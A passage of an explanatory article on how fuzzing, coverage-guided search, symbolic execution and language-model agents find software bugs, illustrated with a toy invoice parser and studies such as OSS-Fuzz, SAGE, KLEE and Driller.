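# Semantic reasoning and brute-force search as ways to find failures in software and AI models

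## Failures, inputs and ways of searching

Software testing means running a program to find out where it goes wrong. Almost every large program contains mistakes, and its maintainers want to find them before a user or an attacker does. They can use brute-force search, running the program on a huge number of inputs and watching for trouble. They can also use semantic reasoning, which relies on what the code and data mean. They study what the program is for and how its code works, then infer where to expect it to break. Machines have done brute-force search for decades, while semantic reasoning about code remained mostly human work until language models became good at it.

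A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and many current models can also read, write and run code. People looking for bad behaviour in an AI model face the same choice between brute force and reasoning, though a model has no source code that specifies line by line how it will respond.

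### The basic terms

The system under test is whatever the tester is trying to break, and its input space is the set of all inputs it could be given. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on judging test results with language models, uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, it is right, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but the tester needs a source for this fact. The oracle is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. According to the review, it is the difficult part of a test, and the rest is usually easy to set up.

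A failure is behaviour that breaks a stated or implied requirement. The definition includes implied requirements because some are too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that a photo viewer must not delete photos. But people can disagree about what is implied. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, or from a user's. It assumes agreement for the purpose of its definitions.

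A bug is a mistake in code that produces failures. It can be harmless for years if no input triggers it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger. In software, that usually means a bug that affects security. A bug that makes a calendar print the wrong weekday, for example, is probably not a vulnerability.

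Much of the code that people want to test is in libraries, which do nothing until another program calls them. The tester therefore writes a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code under test. The harness limits coverage, the record of which parts of the program an input caused to run, because code that the harness never calls never runs. Google (2024) automatically generated new harnesses for open-source projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of testing. In one project, the number of lines that ran rose from 77 to 5,434. The new harnesses also exposed a vulnerability, since fixed, in the encryption library OpenSSL. It had probably been there for two decades, and Google concluded that the existing harnesses could not have found it.

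In these terms, looking for failures is a search problem. If *X* is the input space, *s(x)* is what the system does on input *x*, and *O* is the oracle, the tester wants any *x* in *X* for which *O(s(x))* = "fail". *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing, the best-known automated version of this search, in nearly the same way. A fuzzer automatically generates and runs large numbers of inputs, drawn from a space that includes inputs the developers did not expect. A "bug oracle" then checks each run against a security policy. For early fuzzers, the only policy was that the program must not crash.

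The search is hard because *X* is so large. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave an example in an early lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. His university's machine multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 per second, trying them all would have taken 30,000 years. A processor that does a billion per second would finish in about seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, which makes 2^128 pairs, again too many to try.

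### A toy parser with three faults

A parser is a program that reads a file and turns its bytes into something the rest of the software can use. For example, an online service that stores invoices for many users might use a small parser to read the files they upload. Each file begins with a 4-byte tag that identifies the format, followed by a list of entries and a request for one stored invoice, by number. The parser reads the tag, reads and counts the entries, and returns the invoice, but it has three faults.

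- Fault A sits behind the tag. One particular 4-byte value sends the parser into old code for a format that nobody uses any more, and that code writes outside its block of memory and crashes. Any other tag leads to the ordinary route.
- Fault B sits in the counting. The parser keeps the count in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing larger than 65,535. With one more entry the count wraps round to zero, the parser loses track of how much memory it needs, and it crashes.
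- Fault C sits in the last step. The parser checks that the requested invoice exists and forgets to check that it belongs to the user who asked. It returns another user's record and finishes normally.

Faults A and B are memory-safety bugs, errors that let a program read or write memory it should not. Fault C is a logic bug, which means the program runs normally but does the wrong thing.

Faults like Fault B occur in real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one, now patched, in the video library FFmpeg. The library numbers the slices of a video frame, and it recorded those numbers in a table of 16-bit entries in which 65,535 also meant "no slice here". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, but if the counter reached 65,535, the decoder confused a real slice with an empty place and crashed. The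 mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Fuzzers and human reviewers then missed it until an Anthropic language model found it.

Blind guessing would take about 4.3 billion guesses on average to trigger Fault A. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4 = 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 possible tags. If every guess is random and independent, each has a chance of *p* = 1/2^32 of being right, and the average number of guesses up to the first hit is 1/*p*. Half of all searches succeed within 3 billion guesses, while 37% need more than 4.3 billion. A tester who tried the tags in order, with no repeats, would need half as many guesses on average, but would have to know already which four bytes matter.

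In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a popular fuzzer on an image library for a week and tried 973 million inputs, roughly 1,600 per second. At that rate, trying all 4.3 billion values of a 4-byte tag would take about a month, which is slow but feasible, and several machines would make it faster. But each additional byte multiplies the work by 256, so a 6-byte tag would take about 5,500 years.

A small change in the condition can make a failure much easier to find as well. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar describe a toy program that also reads 4 bytes and fails if at least three of them match given letters. They put the chance of a random hit at about 1 in 2^30. That looks too low, because they count only five failing inputs, as if a non-matching byte could take one value rather than 255. There are 1,021 failing inputs, or one in 4.2 million, and blind guessing finds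 one in under an hour.

The other two faults are hard to find for different reasons. To reach Fault B, random bytes would have to form 65,536 valid entries in a row. Even if each entry needed only one fixed byte to be valid, the chance of this would be one in a number with about 158,000 digits. Fault C is easy to trigger. If the service holds a million invoices, nearly every valid number belongs to somebody else, so random requests trigger the fault almost immediately. The search still misses it when the oracle checks only for crashes, because this fault doesn't cause one.

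### What guides the search

The simplest way to search for failures is to choose inputs without any guidance. The first program called "fuzz", in 1990, generated a stream of random characters and fed it to the program being tested.

A more advanced tool uses feedback from running the system. It might record coverage, keep the inputs that reached new code, and alter those to make its next inputs. This feedback shows which inputs reached new code, but the tool still has no information about what that code does.

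A tool can also analyse the program's logic. Godefroid and his co-authors consider a program that does something special if a 32-bit input *x* equals 10. A random guess has a one in 2^32 chance of triggering this, the same as with Fault A. Their tool runs the program once on, say, *x* = 0, and records that the run took the ordinary branch because *x* ≠ 10. It then negates that condition and solves it to get *x* = 10. The second run uses this input and reaches the special branch, which would take 4.3 billion random guesses on average.

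None of this helps with Fault C, because nothing in the parser's logic marks the returned invoice as wrong. Recognizing the problem requires knowing that invoices are private, which is a fact about the system's purpose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A person who reads the code with its purpose in mind can notice the missing check. In principle, a code-reasoning agent can too. Such an agent is a language model that reads code, forms hypotheses about bugs and runs tests to check them.

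These four approaches overlap. Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers by how much of a program's semantics they observe in each run. Black-box tools observe only inputs and outputs, white-box tools analyse the internals, and grey-box tools get partial information such as coverage. They concede that the lines are "not always clear", since black-box tools may collect some information about their runs and white-box tools often approximate. The logical search of Godefroid and colleagues also combines approaches, since it starts from a well-formed file and uses coverage to decide which new input to pursue first.

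Language models have made the two approaches even harder to separate. Google's Chrome team has used them since 2023 to extend the coverage of its fuzzers. In CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), a language model supervises the fuzzing from the first analysis of the code onwards. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* presents Gondar, which pairs language-model agents with a coverage-guided fuzzer because the hard bugs needed meaningful, structured inputs that random changes could not produce. Agents also do a fair amount of brute-force searching themselves. Carlini and colleagues launched several hundred runs over FFmpeg, with many copies of the agent assigned to different files. "Semantic" and "brute-force" are best seen as two ends of a scale, with most working tools somewhere between them. Large projects often use tools from several points on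 that scale at once. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) reports that Google regularly runs both a fuzzer and a language-model bug finder on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and recommends that other vendors do the same.

### Why finding no failure does not show that none exists

Suppose a tester runs the toy parser on 973 million random tags, which takes a week at the pace above. If the parser contains Fault A, the chance that the tester sees no crash is (1 − 1/2^32)^973,000,000, or about 80%.

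Dijkstra concluded from his multiplications that testing in general can be used to "show the presence of bugs but never to show their ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception, when the set of inputs is finite and small enough to try them all. A patient tester could try every value of the 4-byte tag with the rest of the file held fixed, but not every file that might follow the tag.

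Böhme tries to estimate the risk that remains when a fuzzing run has found no crashes. He adapts a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen, treating each path through the program as a species. The number of paths that exactly one input has taken, divided by the number of inputs so far, approximates the chance that the next input takes a new path. Since an undiscovered crash would be a new path, this is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one. In his test on the image library, 447 such paths among 63.6 million inputs gave an estimate of 7 in a million after 12 hours. After a day, the estimate had dropped to 8 in 10 million. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and no crash.

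A tester can use this estimate to decide when to stop. But Böhme says the statistics cover only the inputs that this fuzzer can generate from its starting files. The estimate also measures only the chance of triggering a failure with random inputs. A random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering Fault A, but an attacker who has read the code can trigger it in one try.

Covering a faulty line of code does not guarantee that a test will find the fault. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem, because the line fails only when the counter has a particular value. Testing missed the OpenSSL bug because no harness reached it. Tests could trigger Fault C thousands of times in a week without detecting it, unless the tester had an oracle that could check who owned each invoice.

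Better tools will narrow these gaps, but theory rules out closing them in general. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every possible program. Whether a program can reach an exploitable state is such a question. It is still possible to prove a particular program correct. Dijkstra favoured doing this by studying the program's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must. He also admitted that in practice the amount of reasoning often becomes excessive and bugs remain.

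## Coverage-guided fuzzing

In 1990, Miller and colleagues introduced fuzzing by running 88 programs on random strings, which crashed more than 24% of them, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026). But random strings rarely get past a parser's first check, and much of a modern program runs only after input passes such checks. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets past them in small steps, each building on an input that reached new code.

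### How the loop works

The tester supplies the program, a harness and a few seeds, which are existing inputs such as ordinary invoice files. The procedure that Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, give for the rest is short:

```
pool = the seeds
seen = all coverage from running the seeds
repeat until time runs out:
    parent = pick an input from pool
    child  = change parent at random
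    coverage, failure = run the program on child
    if failure:
        save child and report it
    else if coverage contains anything not in seen:
        add child to pool
        add coverage to seen
```

A random change, or mutation, might flip one bit or add one to a number. Users can also write custom mutations for a particular format. Ding and Le Goues describe the procedure as a genetic search, in which inputs that add new coverage are kept and mutated again.

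To measure coverage, the tester compiles the program with extra instructions that record each edge, which is a move from one block of code to the next. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the most common fuzzers (AFL++, libFuzzer and honggfuzz) keep a table of edges and mark the ones that each input triggers. This takes little time, so a fuzzer can often still run hundreds or thousands of inputs per second.

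The tester usually adds a sanitizer too, because many forbidden operations do not crash a program. AddressSanitizer, the most important one here, stops the program when it reads or writes outside its allocated memory. Other sanitizers detect arithmetic overflow or reads of uninitialized memory.

### The loop on the toy parser

Suppose ordinary invoice files start with the tag INVC, files in the forgotten format start with BILL, and the parser compares tags one letter at a time, stopping at the first mismatch. The fuzzer starts from an ordinary file. Almost all its changes to the tag leave coverage unchanged because the comparison with BILL still fails at the first letter. Then a random change produces BNVC. The parser now compares the second letter too, which covers a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps the file. Later changes turn the tag into BIVC, then BILC, then BILL, which triggers Fault A.

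Each step searches the 256 possible values of a single byte. If the fuzzer tried the values in order, four steps would take at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. The whole tag has 2^32 possible values, about four million times as many.

A real fuzzer needs more attempts than this because it isn't told which bytes form the tag. In a 1,000-byte file, changing one random byte to a random value makes the right step once in 256,000 attempts on average, so all four steps take about a million attempts, or 11 minutes at the 1,600 runs per second of Böhme's experiment. If the fuzzer picks evenly from a pool of ten files, it takes ten times as long, or just under two hours. The advantage of guidance grows with the length of the tag. Trying every 6-byte tag would take about 5,500 years at this speed, while six guided steps from a single file take 16 minutes.

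This depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison. If the parser reads the tag as one 32-bit number and compares it in a single operation, there is only one edge to discover. BILC gives the same coverage as INVC, and the fuzzer is back to 4.3 billion guesses. Some fuzzers avoid this by recording the values that a program compares and copying the expected value into the next input.

Coverage does not help the fuzzer find Fault B. The parser counts entries in a loop, which has one edge leading in, one from its end back to its start, and one leading out. A file with two entries runs all three edges. A file with 65,535 entries, one short of the crash, runs the same three, so the fuzzer discards it. To trigger the fault, the fuzzer would have to go from a handful of entries to 65,536 in a single mutation. AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, keeps a rough count of how often each edge ran, but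 it groups all counts of 128 or more together.

The limits that keep fuzzers fast make Fault B even harder to find. According to GitHub, AFL caps inputs at 1 MB, and fuzzers typically allow each run only 1 to 10 milliseconds. If an entry in the toy format takes more than 16 bytes, any file that triggers Fault B exceeds the cap. Some real counters are far larger than the parser's. One overflow in the XML library libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 GB. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, involves a 32-bit counter, and a demonstration of it took 12 hours to run.

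Edge coverage leaves out the values of variables in general, not only in loops. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer had run one function of a small web server 1,910 times without a crash. The function divides by zero when one field of the request equals 4,312. Recording comparisons would not help, because the code never compares this field with anything. Edge coverage also does not record the order in which blocks run. If a program passes its data through several plugins that change shared variables, running them in a different order may put the program in a very different state while coverage stays the same.

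Besides edges, fuzzers can record which code ran just before each edge, or sort a variable's values into ranges and treat each range as new coverage. GitHub recommends sorting values this way only for a few variables, which a person has to choose. According to *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing* (Smith, 2023), feedback that is too fine makes every new input count as interesting, so the fuzzer is close to searching blindly again, while feedback that is too coarse makes it throw away inputs that were on the right track.

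### Fuzzilli: generating valid programs

A JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the programs in web pages, has much stricter input requirements than the toy parser, whose first check was four bytes long. If a fuzzer changes random bytes in a JavaScript program, the result is often invalid, and the engine rejects it before running most of the engine's own code. Generative fuzzers avoid this by building inputs according to the rules of the format. Samuel Groß of Google wrote Fuzzilli, which does this for JavaScript.

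Fuzzilli stores the programs in its pool in an intermediate language called FuzzIL. Each line performs one simple operation and stores any result in a numbered variable. In Smith's example, a function takes an argument, makes an array of three copies of it, loads the number 1, and uses that number to get part of the array. A mutation might change the number or add a line that sets the array's length to 100. Fuzzilli can also splice programs, copying a few connected lines from one into another and renumbering the variables to fit. It then translates the new program into JavaScript, runs it in the engine, and uses coverage to decide whether to keep it, as in the basic loop.

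Because Fuzzilli mutates operations rather than characters, its programs are always syntactically valid and define every variable before using it. They can still fail when they run, for instance by calling something that is not a function. Fuzzilli's developers aim for more than half of the programs to run without such errors.

This matters most for the just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used code into fast machine code while the program is running. A program that stops at its first error ends before this compiler runs. In *Fuzzilli*, Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier fuzzers were unlikely to find bugs in these compilers because the programs they generated did not exercise them. Their fuzzer, also called Fuzzilli, found 17 confirmed vulnerabilities in six months. It now runs continuously on V8, the engine in Chrome, and Groß says it usually picks up new code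 within a few hours. From April to September 2026 it found 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, compared with 45 for Big Sleep, Google's language-model bug finder.

Even with valid programs, coverage gives little guidance on how to combine language features. Smith illustrates this with a vulnerability from 2016. A script asks for part of an array, and the engine calls a function defined in the script to work out how large that part should be. The function shrinks the array, but the engine still uses the old length and reads memory beyond the array's end. Triggering the bug requires an object with such a function, an operation that shrinks an array, and a request for part of an array. Each of these runs new code when the fuzzer first produces it, so all three end up in the pool. But combining them in one program may not run any new code, so nothing steers the fuzzer towards doing it.

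Smith's team responded by building more knowledge of JavaScript into the mutations. One new mutation temporarily replaces an object with a recorder that logs which properties the engine looks up, and Fuzzilli then supplies those properties. Another tries random operations on a value to find out which ones work. Both found new bugs. Researchers can also write a template for the kind of program they suspect will trigger a bug and let Fuzzilli fill in the gaps by brute force, so that their understanding of how engines break guides much of the search.

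### The record of OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source software for free. A project's maintainers write the harnesses and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz builds the software once a day by default and runs the harnesses on Google's machines. When it finds a failure, it checks for an existing report of the same bug and reduces the input to a smaller one that still causes the failure. It also reruns this input on older versions to find the change that introduced the bug. The maintainers get a private report, which normally becomes public within 90 days.

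Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that, five months after its launch, the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs. The latest totals on Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, are more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, as of May 2025. Kato and colleagues count 1,320 projects by August 2025. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the rate of false alarms near zero, as one would expect of a method that reports a bug only after making the program fail.

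Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 of the service's bug reports, from 316 projects, dating from May 2016 to October 2020. The most common kinds fall into four groups:

| Share of all bugs | Kinds of bug | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | timeouts, running out of memory, null dereferences, stack overflows, memory leaks, aborts | the program stops or slows down |
| 23% | integer overflows, failed assertions, undefined shifts, divisions by zero | the program does something its authors did not intend |
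| 14% | reading outside a buffer, or reading uninitialised or freed memory | private data may leak |
| 2% | writing outside a buffer | an attacker may be able to run their own code |

Most of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found were not very dangerous, but 438 of them (2%) were among the most serious. Assertions, which are checks that programmers write into their own code, let a fuzzer detect some mistakes unrelated to memory.

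OSS-Fuzz found half of the bugs within 5 days of the change that introduced them. The median was longer for timeouts, at 32 days, and for out-of-memory bugs, at 15 days. Ding and Le Goues suggest that this is because such bugs can come from runaway loops, and coverage often ignores how many times a loop runs. Coverage misses Fault B for the same reason. Developers left 22% of all the bugs unfixed, including most of the 13% that OSS-Fuzz could not reproduce reliably. They fixed half of the rest within 5.3 days and 90% within 90 days.

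The figure of 5 days may be too low, though. Kato and colleagues cite another study of OSS-Fuzz, by Keller and colleagues, in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, although developers took only about 2 days once they had a report. The two studies probably date a bug's introduction differently. Ding and Le Goues rely on OSS-Fuzz's reruns of older versions, which may date a bug to the day a harness could first reach it, even if it had been in the code for years.

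Many projects already contained such old mistakes when fuzzing began. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, though the rate later settled at around 2% per session. Coverage rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and in only 21% of those that did not. That fits the idea behind the loop, but it is weak evidence that higher coverage caused the finds. Coverage also fell more often in sessions that found bugs (28% against 18%). Shirai and colleagues attribute this to large code changes, which can introduce bugs and change coverage at the same time.

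### Code that the fuzzer never reaches

In 2023, Google put OSS-Fuzz's average coverage at around 30% of a project's code. The main way to raise coverage was to write more harnesses, which maintainers, often volunteers, had to do by hand until language models began to help. Poor harnesses are also a common reason for fuzzers to get stuck. Shirai and colleagues cite an analysis in which harness design accounted for 61.7% of the obstacles that stopped coverage from growing.

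A researcher at GitHub Security Lab audited projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz for years, and GitHub describes three that still had serious bugs. One was GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops. It had been fuzzed continuously for seven years, yet the audit found 29 new vulnerabilities. Its two harnesses covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and fuzzing covered 93% of the compression library bzip2. Because fuzzing had never reached most of GStreamer's code, it is hard to call these bugs a failure of the search.

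Poppler looked much better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But it depends on other libraries for fonts, images and drawing, and OSS-Fuzz had apparently compiled these without the instructions that record coverage. A fuzzer may still run such code, but it gets no signal when it reaches a new part. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an old scanned-document format. OSS-Fuzz did not include DjVuLibre, which contained a critical vulnerability that an attacker could exploit by getting somebody to open a file. Few people still use the format, but the library was installed by default on millions of machines.

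Fuzzing left a different gap in Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata. People who fuzz media software concentrate on the code that reads files, because attackers can supply those files, and give less attention to the code that writes them. GitHub blames this for the vulnerabilities that outside researchers kept finding in Exiv2 after more than three years of fuzzing. Attackers can sometimes reach the code that writes files too, for example on a server that converts images for its users.

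Coverage can also decline over time. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, Shirai and colleagues found that the number of lines the fuzzer ran stayed nearly constant over 2,247 daily reports while the code kept growing. Sometimes the fuzzer doesn't run at all because the build fails. Kato and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail, and GitHub warns that maintainers may believe Google is protecting a project that has stopped building. Harnesses can also have bugs. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed corrections, 45 of which the auditors or maintainers had confirmed or accepted.

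### State that builds up over several messages

Unlike the toy parser, which reads one file and stops, a network service receives a series of messages, and its response to each one depends on the earlier ones. Under TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, two machines must exchange opening messages before either can send data. A fuzzer that starts from scratch on every run has to get this opening right each time, and a random change to it can make all the later messages useless. Coverage is also a poor guide here, because the same code may run in two very different situations and produce the same coverage.

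libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to a network, had this problem. It came with several harnesses, but the one for TCP failed to open connections, according to Marchand (2026), in *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539*. Marchand, who works at the security company Quarkslab, developed a fuzzer that uses snapshots instead. A snapshot is a copy of the program's entire state at one moment. The fuzzer can take one partway through a connection and return to it before each new test, so it does not have to repeat the opening.

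The new fuzzer reached a serious bug in the TCP code, but nobody at Quarkslab noticed. Two researchers at STAR Labs reported the same bug around the same time, in May 2026. The bug affects only libslirp versions before 4.9.2, according to CIRCL's *libslirp TCP URG OOB Read Information Leak* (2026).

The bug went unseen because libslirp allocates two 128 KiB blocks of memory per connection and manages the space inside them itself. When it handled data marked as urgent, it checked a length against the size of a different buffer instead of the amount of valid data it had. A subtraction could then go below zero, which makes an unsigned 32-bit number wrap round to more than 4 billion. As a result, the library sent out the whole contents of a block, sometimes including leftovers from other connections. This caused no crash, and AddressSanitizer didn't report it because the reads stayed inside the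 block.

Marchand later showed that a sanitizer for arithmetic overflow reports the faulty subtraction. This is the easier fix, but programmers sometimes let numbers wrap around on purpose, so somebody has to review the reports and suppress the harmless ones. The other option is to tell AddressSanitizer which bytes inside each area are in use at any moment. Marchand considers this more laborious and easier to get wrong, but also more reliable, since it would detect the forbidden read itself rather than a side effect that similar bugs might lack.

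## Symbolic execution

Coverage doesn't help a fuzzer guess a tag that the program compares in one operation, but the program itself contains the right value. Symbolic execution treats the input as unknown, works out which conditions the input must meet to reach a given piece of code, and solves them like equations. The technique dates from the mid-1970s. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes its purpose as testing whether a piece of software can violate certain properties.

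### Running a program on unknowns

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) starts with a procedure that adds three numbers, A, B and C, by computing A + B and B + C, adding the results, and subtracting B. An ordinary test with 1, 3 and 5 correctly returns 9 but leaves all other inputs unchecked. King runs the procedure on the symbols α₁, α₂ and α₃ instead. The variables then hold formulas, and the procedure returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃, so a single run checks the sum for all integers.

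Branches make this harder, since the direction a program takes may depend on the symbols. King's system therefore keeps a path constraint, the condition that the inputs must meet for the program to reach the current point. It starts as "true". At a branch with condition *q*, the system checks whether the path constraint implies *q* or "not *q*". If it implies either, only one direction is possible and the run continues that way. Otherwise the run splits into two copies, one that adds *q* to its path constraint and one that adds "not *q*".

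These splits form a tree in which each complete path covers a separate class of inputs. King's example program searches a sorted array for a value by repeatedly halving the range. For five elements, the tree has eleven complete paths, because the value can equal any of the five or fall into one of the six gaps around them. Together, these symbolic runs cover every value and every sorted array of that length.

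To get a test from a path, the tool passes the path's constraint to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical condition. The solver returns such values, shows that none exist, or runs out of time.

King's ideal version of symbolic execution assumes whole numbers of unlimited size, so the toy parser's count would never wrap round and Fault B would not exist. Later tools model the fixed-width numbers that real machines use.

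### The toy parser again

Suppose the parser reads its tag as one 32-bit number. Let *t*₁ to *t*₄ be the four bytes, each between 0 and 255. The letters of BILL have the codes 66, 73, 76 and 76, so the path constraint for Fault A is

2²⁴·*t*₁ + 2¹⁶·*t*₂ + 2⁸·*t*₃ + *t*₄ = 1,112,099,916

Only one set of bytes satisfies this, and one solver call returns it. If the parser compares the letters one at a time, the constraint is *t*₁ = 66 ∧ *t*₂ = 73 ∧ *t*₃ = 76 ∧ *t*₄ = 76, where ∧ means "and", and it is just as easy to solve. A 6-byte tag would only add two more bytes to the equation.

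A tool can also use the solver to check whether any input on the current path could make a dangerous operation fail, for example by making a divisor zero. This check should find the division by zero in GitHub's small web server, where coverage gave no guidance.

Fault B is much harder. Suppose each entry has a flag that marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, and the parser branches on it. One entry gives two paths, two entries give four, and *n* independent branches give up to 2ⁿ. This exponential growth is known as path explosion. Twenty entries give over a million paths, and the 65,536 entries that trigger the fault give 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

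All of those paths crash, and the constraint for any one of them is long but simple. The difficulty is choosing to explore one. A search that tries short files first will never get that far. One that always goes deeper would eventually reach the crash, but in other programs it would waste time repeating harmless loops.

### Following a real run

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") follows one ordinary run and then negates a condition from it, rather than exploring the whole tree at once. Godefroid and colleagues used this method to get from *x* = 0 to *x* = 10, and built it into SAGE, a Microsoft tool for large applications. A single run of Excel on a 45,000-byte file executes nearly a billion instructions, so SAGE is designed to generate as many new inputs as possible from each run.

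The article *SAGE* shows how with a program that reads four bytes and fails if they spell "bad!". A first run on "good" gives the path constraint

*i*₀ ≠ b ∧ *i*₁ ≠ a ∧ *i*₂ ≠ d ∧ *i*₃ ≠ !

SAGE negates each condition in turn, keeps the conditions before it, and drops those after it. Negating the third, for example, gives *i*₀ ≠ b ∧ *i*₁ ≠ a ∧ *i*₂ = d, which "godd" satisfies. The first run therefore leads to four new inputs. Repeating the procedure covers all 2⁴ = 16 paths, including the one that fails. In larger programs SAGE can't cover every path, so it continues from the input that ran the most new instructions.

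Microsoft tested SAGE on a bug in the Windows code that reads animated cursors, which it had fixed with an emergency patch in April 2007. Extensive random fuzzing of that code had missed the bug. SAGE started from an arbitrary valid cursor file, with no knowledge of the format, and recorded 341 conditions on its first run. It produced a crashing file after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests on one processor core. That is about one test every 3.6 seconds, while Böhme's fuzzer ran some 1,600 inputs per second. However, because the bug was already known, the developers knew which part of Windows to test.

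SAGE also found new bugs. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) reports that Microsoft ran this kind of testing on hundreds of Windows applications from 2007 to 2012, using over 400 machine-years of computation. SAGE found one third of all the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7. Teams usually ran it last, so the other tools had missed these bugs. The figure does not show how SAGE would have compared with a simple fuzzer if both had started on untested code. *SAGE* recommends simple fuzzing first for such code and suggests using both methods in practice.

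### KLEE and the standard Unix tools

*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) returned to exploring many paths at once. KLEE copies the program's state whenever both directions of a branch are possible. It chooses which copy to run next partly at random and partly by favouring those close to code that no test has covered. When a path ends or hits an error, KLEE solves the path constraint and saves the solution as a test, which the tester can run on the original program.

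Much of the work on KLEE went into making symbolic execution practical. Small programs often produced tens of thousands of simultaneous states within minutes, and one reached 95,982. At first, solving constraints took 92% of the running time. KLEE now drops constraints that are irrelevant to a query and reuses earlier answers. In one experiment, these two changes cut the average time for the same work from 300 seconds to 20.

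The main test of KLEE was on Coreutils, 89 standard Unix programs for everyday jobs such as listing and sorting files. Running for about an hour per program, KLEE generated tests that covered 84.5% of the code, not counting libraries. The developers' tests, written over 15 years, covered 67.7%. But the developers' tests usually check that a program prints the right output, whereas KLEE only looked for crashes and similar errors.

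Cadar and colleagues also compared KLEE with random testing on 15 of the programs. KLEE covered far more code, and giving the random tester 44% more tests raised its average coverage by only 1%. The random tester didn't use coverage to choose its inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how KLEE would do against a coverage-guided fuzzer.

Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs, ten of them in Coreutils. Three of those ten dated from 1992 or earlier. One was in *pr*, which lays out text for printing. Its programmers had assumed that a remainder could not be negative, but backspaces in the text could make it negative, and the program then wrote past the end of a buffer. KLEE also found that an overflow check in the experimental operating system HiStar missed overflows when one of the numbers was very large. KLEE could find this because the numbers were symbols, so the solver could pick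 a large value directly, whereas the count in the toy parser grows only by going round a loop.

KLEE could also find some logic bugs if it had something to compare a program with. Cadar and colleagues ran 67 of the Coreutils programs alongside their counterparts in BusyBox, a smaller set for embedded devices, and looked for inputs that made each pair's outputs differ. In one case, the BusyBox version of a file-comparison program treated two different files as identical.

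### Driller: calling the solver only when the fuzzer is stuck

By 2016, coverage-guided fuzzers were good at exploring code where many different inputs are acceptable. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) therefore used symbolic execution only for checks that require one particular value. It starts with the fuzzer AFL and, when AFL stops finding new code, symbolically retraces the inputs AFL has kept. Every byte is held at its existing value, so there is only one path to follow. Where the other side of a branch would lead to new code, Driller briefly lifts this restriction and solves for an input that goes there. AFL then continues from the new input.

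The researchers tested Driller on 126 programs that DARPA, a US defence research agency, provided for an automated bug-finding contest. Each method had up to 24 hours per program.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver produced useful new inputs for 13 of them. These inputs led to nine more crashes, six of which neither method had found alone. In those 13 programs, AFL had initially found only 28% of the transitions between blocks of code that the experiment uncovered. Symbolic execution found another 15% directly, and AFL found the remaining 57% by mutating the inputs the solver produced.

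The contest's programs were deliberately varied and difficult, but they were built for the contest. In the mailing-list discussion *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (Eißfeldt, 2016), Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, called the approach viable and said that finding new bugs in well-fuzzed, real-world code would be stronger evidence.

### Where symbolic execution gets stuck

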